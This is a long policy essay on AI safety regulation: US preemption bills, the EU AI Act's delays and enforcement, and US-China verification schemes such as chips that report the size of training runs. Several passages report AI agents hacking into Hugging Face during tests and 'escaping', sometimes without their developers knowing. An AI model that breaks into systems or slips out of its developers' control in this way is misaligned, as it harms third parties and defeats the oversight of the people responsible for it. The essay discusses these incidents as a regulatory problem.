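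Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the frontier safety laws do. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

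On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, it would override a state law that allowed 15 days, as Fiefia's bill did, but not one that allowed only 24 hours. The original clause would have stopped states from adding either deadline.

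Someone would also have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state's yearly audit of a developer's paperwork was more protective than a federal audit of the model itself every two years. A federal minimum would also leave companies with different rules in different states, which the industry wanted to avoid. But it would address the competitive problem in the two-developer game, since no American developer above the threshold could gain an advantage by skipping the basic checks. The fear of losing customers to a careless domestic rival is therefore a reason to set a national minimum, but not to stop states from requiring more.

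The November midterm elections made a stronger bill more likely, but not certain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It cites a *Politico* report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would reportedly also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

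Without Republican support, the revised bill could pass the House, but it would be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to introduce the revised version as a new bill. She had not released its full text by the end of November. At the debate in December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive.

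## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed duties

An American state that regulates AI on its own may lose business to its neighbours, and the federal government may override its law. The European Union has less reason to worry about companies moving away, because its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to anyone who sells an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the seller is based. A developer can avoid the Act only by giving up a market of about 450 million people.

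Two parts of the Act come close to a verifiable safety requirement. The rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were mostly due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them days beforehand. The EU did not postpone the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission, its executive, gained the power to enforce them that month.

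### What a high-risk system must show

An AI system counts as high-risk if people use it in certain sensitive fields. The National Law Review's summary lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The developer must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, the developer must check that it meets these requirements, a step called a conformity assessment.

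A company that sells software for ranking job applicants does this assessment itself, writes technical documentation and signs a declaration that the software complies. Nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before the sale, though national authorities can ask for it later. Face recognition and other biometric systems may need an independent assessor, but a developer that fully follows official standards doesn't need one. AI inside a medical device goes through the device's existing approval procedure, which often involves an outside assessor. So for most stand-alone systems, the Act requires only the developer's own tests, which are the weakest grade of evidence, and a signature that makes the developer answerable for them.

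The official standards matter because the Act is vague about what counts as good enough. For example, it requires "sufficiently representative" training data but doesn't specify how to measure this or how large a gap is acceptable. Standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests, and regulators presume that a company that follows them complies with the Act. Without them, a developer has to guess what its evidence must show, and an inspector has little to check that evidence against. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

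### What the most capable models must show

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must address.

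Independent experts drafted a code of practice that spells out how to do this, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary but gives a developer less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risks. It also writes a kind of safety case for each new model, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

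Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate very capable models but does not require outsiders to run the evaluations. The requirement to use outside testers comes from the code, which allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one that a developer has already shown to be safe. A company that has not signed the code could argue that testing in-house is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the duty as firmer than it is in November 2026, when she told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

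The AI Office can question a developer's report, but the developer does not need the Office's approval before releasing the model. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to wait for the FAA's certificate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to independently verify developers' claims about computing power and test results.

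### How the deadline moved

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that talks between the EU's lawmakers failed in late April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours of negotiation. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

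| | Stand-alone high-risk systems | AI inside regulated products | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main evidence** | Technical documentation and a signed declaration | The same, within the product's usual approval | Evaluations, a risk framework and a report on each model |
| **Who checks before sale** | Usually the developer | Often an independent assessor | The developer, normally with outside evaluators if it signed the code |
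| **Who can check later** | National authorities | National authorities | The AI Office |
| **Original start** | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Start after the Omnibus** | December 2027 | August 2028 | Unchanged |

Four causes could explain the delay: unfinished standards, lobbying by European companies, worry about Europe's competitiveness and pressure from the United States.

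The official papers attribute the postponement mainly to late standards. In its proposal, the European Commission said that standards were missing and that member states were late in naming authorities and assessors, which could raise companies' costs and slow innovation. The final text, as published by the Council of the EU, also cites the "delayed preparation of standards". The standards were in fact late, which is easy to check.

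The delay in standards doesn't fully explain the postponement. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards but kept the late date, so the duties will wait until then even if the standards are ready sooner. They may have done so only because companies can plan more easily around a fixed date. The Act also let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, though the Commission may have lacked the time and expertise to do so.

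In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year delay, or "clock-stop". A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. This sequence suggests that the companies had some influence, but the standards were still unfinished in November, so the Commission might have changed its mind without pressure from the companies.

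There is better evidence of lobbying for another change in the Omnibus, under which AI in machinery no longer has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. AI Law Wiki attributes this change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. Late standards cannot explain the exemption, because it is permanent, although avoiding double regulation is a reasonable aim in itself.

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, was an influential advocate of the worry about competitiveness. In his 2024 report for the Commission, he blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk duties. In the two-developer game, this worry is mostly about *v*, the cost of verification, and less about *d*, the sales a developer loses by verifying alone. A German company selling hiring software in Europe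 would not lose European customers to an American rival by doing the assessment, because the rival would have to do it too. But a European factory that pays more for its AI could lose export orders to a Chinese factory that doesn't.

American pressure is the weakest explanation for the delay. Vice-President JD Vance did warn European leaders against excessive AI regulation in February 2025. That August, the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the statement did not mention the AI Act. President Trump's sharpest threat came only in July 2026, two months after the deal on the Omnibus. If the EU had mainly wanted to please the United States, it would probably have postponed the duties on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American companies.

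Lawmakers' choices about what to postpone and what to keep fit the official explanation fairly well. The duties for general-purpose models, which had a finished code, went ahead even though the companies had asked in their letter to delay them too. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Regulators can apply a ban like this without waiting for a technical standard. The missing standards therefore probably explain why the EU had to act on the high-risk duties, while concern for European industry helps explain why it chose a long delay over a quick substitute.

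### Four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access general-purpose models to evaluate them, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about 11 days' revenue, whereas a fine under California's law is at most about 18 hours' revenue for a large developer. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)), which could cost the developer all its European sales.

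So far the Commission has mainly asked companies for information, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set dealt with security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until August and now expects companies to have their documents ready.

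The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic gave the AI Office its first hard case. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. By November, however, Virkkunen had said that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. A duty to report cannot help when the developer doesn't know about an incident, which differs from the Boeing case, where staff knew about MCAS and did not tell the regulator.

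It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the lawyers are right, the duties would start too late for some of the most serious dangers, a criticism Apollo Research also made of testing only finished models.

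In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model under these rules.

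The AI Office is small for its workload. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts its staff at 145, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office is building its own secure environments for testing models so that it doesn't have to rely only on developers' reports.

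### Access to the European market as leverage

Like the trade limits in the chemical weapons treaty, the Act uses market access as leverage. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the resulting spread of European rules the Brussels effect. How far the rules spread depends on the cost of complying. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of 5, bears none of the harm its system does, and must spend 2 on verification to sell in Europe. If Europe accounts for a fifth of its sales, the developer leaves, because it loses 1 in sales and saves 2 on verification. It would stay only if Europe accounted for more than 40 per cent of its sales, or more than 10 per cent if verification cost 0.5.

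Once a developer has verified a model, the evidence is just as good for customers outside Europe. But the developer can also sell a more restricted version in Europe or release the model there later, in which case the rest of the world gains little from the European rule.

Most leading Western developers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. This is weaker evidence for the Brussels effect than it seems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had safety policies, so the safety chapter may have changed little for them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it found another part of the code harder to accept. Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are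 not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Act binds all these companies if they sell in Europe, whether or not they signed, but the Commission has less power over a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Some companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features there until the following year, blaming an EU competition law. Meta said the same year that it would not release its new models for handling images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, with data protection as its main concern. These decisions show that companies can launch elsewhere first, although neither was about the AI Act's safety duties, which did not yet apply. Launching elsewhere first becomes more attractive the longer a safety requirement delays release.

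The United States has leverage too, because European companies want to sell there. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the competition law that Apple had blamed, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission kept the fine, and in September Google changed how it displays search results. The EU can therefore act against a large American company despite a threat, but it has not yet tried to take a frontier model off the market. Doing so would hurt both the developer and the European businesses that use the model.

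European leaders don't seem to think market access is enough. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since the American midterm elections, after failing to win Trump over. One reason to want such an agreement is that the AI Act exempts military systems.

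## The United States and China: safety checks between rivals

The EU can enforce its rules on any developer that wants European customers, but not on a Chinese developer that sells only in China or an army that builds AI for its own use. The United States has the same problem with China, and American opponents of safety rules often argue that it is too risky for a country to restrict its own developers when its main rival does not.

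### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei accepts part of this argument. In the last step of his plan for pacing AI, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and he warns that compliance will be hard to verify. Without such coordination, he argues, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. If they slow down by more, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, quotes this passage in her reply to him.

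Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their present speed. If the Americans work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and it is gone after 16 months. If they stop completely, it is gone after eight. In both cases the total delay is eight months, so the size of the lead determines how much the United States can delay on its own before China catches up.

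Estimates of the American lead vary widely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said in September 2026 that it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two. Qian writes that China is always months behind on benchmarks of general capability. Anthropic wrote in May that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Neither Trump nor Anthropic is a neutral judge, since Trump was presenting the lead as an American success and Anthropic was urging the country not to squander it.

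The difference matters because Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. A lead as long as Trump claims might cover that, but an eight-month lead would not. Amodei also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, an eight-month lead would cover only two to four waits.

This arithmetic probably exaggerates how fast the lead would shrink, because Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers who rely on it would have less to learn from if American models improved more slowly. Amodei supports measures against unauthorised distillation, better protection against model theft, and limits on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them,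 according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Whether any lead would be large enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice they always want a larger one, which makes "get ahead first" a permanent argument against regulation.

She thinks people discount the measured gap because they fear that China has some other advantage that will soon close it, and she goes through the candidates:

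- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but cheap power cannot replace the advanced chips that its developers lack.
- **Data.** Developers now get more of their gains from the later stages of training, which need specialised data. Chinese suppliers of such data are at a much earlier stage than American ones.

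Qian makes a good case that these advantages would not let China catch up during a short slowdown. She does not show how small a lead would still be safe, but neither do the people she criticises. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it should last.

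Trump's remarks support Qian. He claimed that the United States had a long lead and still said that it was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump wants to keep the lead, whereas Amodei would use it to make time for safety work. If a narrow lead and a wide lead both count as reasons to reject a rule, the size of the lead does not determine the decision.

Anyone who makes this argument seriously should be able to say how long a rule would delay a model and how large a lead would make that delay acceptable. A company can publish a safety plan or admit an auditor without holding back a model for long, so the argument gives little reason to oppose rules that require these steps. It is much stronger against a rule that keeps a model switched off until it is proven safe.

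### China's rules and its objection to slowing down

China already requires some checks before release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is closer in form to a verifiable safety requirement than California's law, because officials receive evidence before launch. But much of that evidence concerns political and other forbidden content, and the measures exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they would not cover an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test.

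China's policy has since moved closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have also announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle, which could extend the checks to development.

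Chinese developers used to publish little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6 per cent of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent evaluations, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. These steps are recent and voluntary, but they are evidence against the belief that Chinese companies would ignore safety whatever their American rivals did.

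The Chinese government rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Trivium China Podcast reports that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes another state paper, the *Global Times*, which described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

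China would rather write rules in a body where it has a leading role. At a summit in late 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

Beijing's suspicion has some basis. In his November essay, Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then agree to slow down while the United States kept its lead and the export controls that help maintain it. Rules on releasing models could also reduce China's influence, since about 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium. But a proposal can serve American interests and still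 lessen a danger to China. The *Global Times* complaint concerns the terms of a slowdown and does not settle whether one on equal terms would be worthwhile.

### From a promise to a claim that someone can check

Both governments say that AI should remain under human control, but that aim is too vague for an inspector to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, discusses how to turn such aims into concrete claims. It distinguishes three ways to check those claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

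Take the claim that nobody used a certain data centre last year to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

- **Oversight** depends on people. Inspectors could visit the site, read its logs and question its staff. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds legal protection for whistleblowers, and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks.
- **Proof** depends on cryptography. Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other party the result, with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Here the program would add up the year's operations, and the inspectors would never see the logs.
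- **Infrastructure** depends on equipment such as chips, network cables and power meters. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests taps on network connections and monitors of power use, combined with intelligence and whistleblowers.

A proof of this kind shows that a calculation took place as stated. Unlike a successful formal verification of a safety property, it is not evidence that the model is safe. It also depends on accurate records, because adding up false logs correctly still gives a false total. Trustworthy equipment can supply the records, but people then have to check that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

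Interest in these methods extends beyond the West. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers should not be the only ones who hold records of what their models did, and that cryptography can convince an outsider without revealing a model's weights or data.

### A chip that reports the size of a training run

The size of training runs is a likely subject for an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence soon.

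A chip could report on its own work in the following way:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign its reports, and inspectors can recognise the signature without knowing the key.
2. A protected circuit counts the chip's operations. Every hour it signs a report that contains the count and a fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if any weight changes, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
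3. Inspectors check the signatures, use the fingerprints to follow each model from one report to the next, and add up the operations.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. If the reports show 10,000 chips working on one model for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the 10²⁶ limit.

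The inspectors learn when the chips ran and how much computation they did, but not the model's weights, training data or training method. Even the total computation could help a rival estimate how capable the model is, and in some of the models of an AI race, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The developer could therefore combine the reports with a cryptographic proof, so that inspectors learn only whether the total is below the limit.

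A government that wanted to cheat would have several options:

| Evasion | Why it could work | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on unregistered chips** | They send no reports | Track chips from the factory and look for unexplained power use |
| **Split a large run into small ones and alter the weights slightly in between** | The fingerprints no longer match | Make every run start from a declared model or from weights that an agreed procedure generates |
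| **Describe training as work for customers** | The count does not show its purpose | Monitor the traffic between chips, which differs in large training runs |
| **Extract a chip's key and forge its reports** | The signatures look genuine | Seal the chips, inspect them and repeat some of the work |

Under managed access, inspectors could choose random segments of the run and recompute them on a machine that both sides trust. If the developer has falsified 2 per cent of the segments, checking 150 of them gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. The developer would have to store enough data to reproduce any segment, and the trusted machine would temporarily hold the developer's secrets.

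Even with honest reports, the scheme would miss a lot. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a quarter as many. The count also doesn't show whether the developer tested the model or made it safe.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can let an outsider confirm what software a chip is running. According to the report, this already allows credible claims about low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale. For the most sensitive computations, governments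 would need to invest heavily in secure data centres and checking equipment. The report concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

That was in July 2025, and in November 2026 Shih and colleagues still described the methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. The technical obstacle is therefore real, but money and political will could probably remove much of it. According to IFP, a Washington research institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

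The two countries may find it harder to trust the chip itself. China is building its own chips, and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). American officials would have to trust keys that a Chinese factory installed. Chinese officials might suspect that a reporting circuit in an American chip sends more information than it should. Export controls help preserve the American lead, but they also give China a reason to move its training onto chips that the United States can't track.

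### The system that nobody declared

Signed reports can show what registered chips did, but they cannot rule out the existence of unregistered ones. Suppose a country has five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The other 50,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. If inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent, the remaining 5,000 chips would need about 19 months.

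Even an honest government might not be able to account for every chip, because chips break, owners resell them and clerks make mistakes. A gap of 50,000 chips in the records would look the same whether the government had lost them or hidden them, and the government could not prove its innocence by producing more records.

A rival can also look for data centres. War on the Rocks points out that they and their power supplies are visible once someone has identified them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 50,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts. That much power use would be difficult to hide, though a government could try by placing the chips beside a factory or inside a military base.

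To show restraint convincingly, a government would have to let its rival choose which sites to visit, including military ones. The chemical weapons treaty formally allows this through challenge inspections. In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, however, negotiators gave up on a comprehensive ban, according to War on the Rocks, and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. An AI agreement might similarly cover large commercial data centres and leave out secret government ones.

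China admits outside inspectors in some fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites there and works alongside Chinese regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI. It is more useful as a precedent for commercial data centres than for military ones. The United States is reluctant to open up its AI to China. Trump said in September that he would rather not, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

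### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 the United States and China reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed extending it to other military uses. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a broader dialogue on AI, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls one of the summit's most important results.

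In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue to be held in November, according to *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026).

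The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks how the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end. A government can pass on only what it knows, and AI companies have sometimes not known what their own agents were doing. Trivium suggests that after a major security incident China might close itself off rather than share what happened, as it did with COVID-19.

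Before the next summit, which was held in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met there, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

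The meeting on 19 November produced general statements. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

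| | What the governments have said | What they have not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | They will alert each other to serious AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it |
| **AI dialogue** | They will discuss risks and benefits | Any limit on what developers may do |
| **Testing before release** | Bessent expects them to exchange best practices | Whether developers must test, and who sees the results |
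| **Military AI** | Humans will take part in major decisions | What counts as taking part, and how either side would check |

The two governments have announced nothing that requires a developer to test a model, delay its release or show evidence of its safety to the other country, or that gives anyone a right to inspect a data centre. They have so far agreed only to things that would not slow either of them down, which is what one would expect if each feared falling behind. But new talks between rivals often start with easy subjects, so this does not prove that they will refuse harder ones. In an AFP report that The Straits Times published before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk.

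### Subjects that rivals could share

The most useful exchange might be about testing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share information on emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as finding new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. It proposes discussing sensitive subjects in the government dialogue and less sensitive ones in meetings of researchers and former officials.

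How much such an exchange gives away depends on what the testers share. American testers could tell Chinese testers that they check whether a model can help an untrained person grow a virus, how they choose the participants, and what result would worry them. This would help China run a similar test. If they also shared the questions and correct answers, they might give away some of the instructions for growing a virus. Test scores would reveal how capable American models are, and the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model could help China improve its own.

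Research on making models obey is also difficult to share. A method that stops an AI agent from ignoring its instructions makes the agent safer, but also more useful to a company or an army. Flaws that AI discovers in widely used software raise a similar problem. Both countries gain if engineers fix a flaw, but whoever hears of it first could use it for an attack.

Tools for checking an agreement are a better subject for joint work, because each side needs the other to trust the tools. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The two countries could begin with a test chip that holds no valuable model and invite each other's engineers to try to forge its reports. The engineers would learn something about breaking into secure chips, so the test chip should not share its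 security design with the chips that protect either country's best models.
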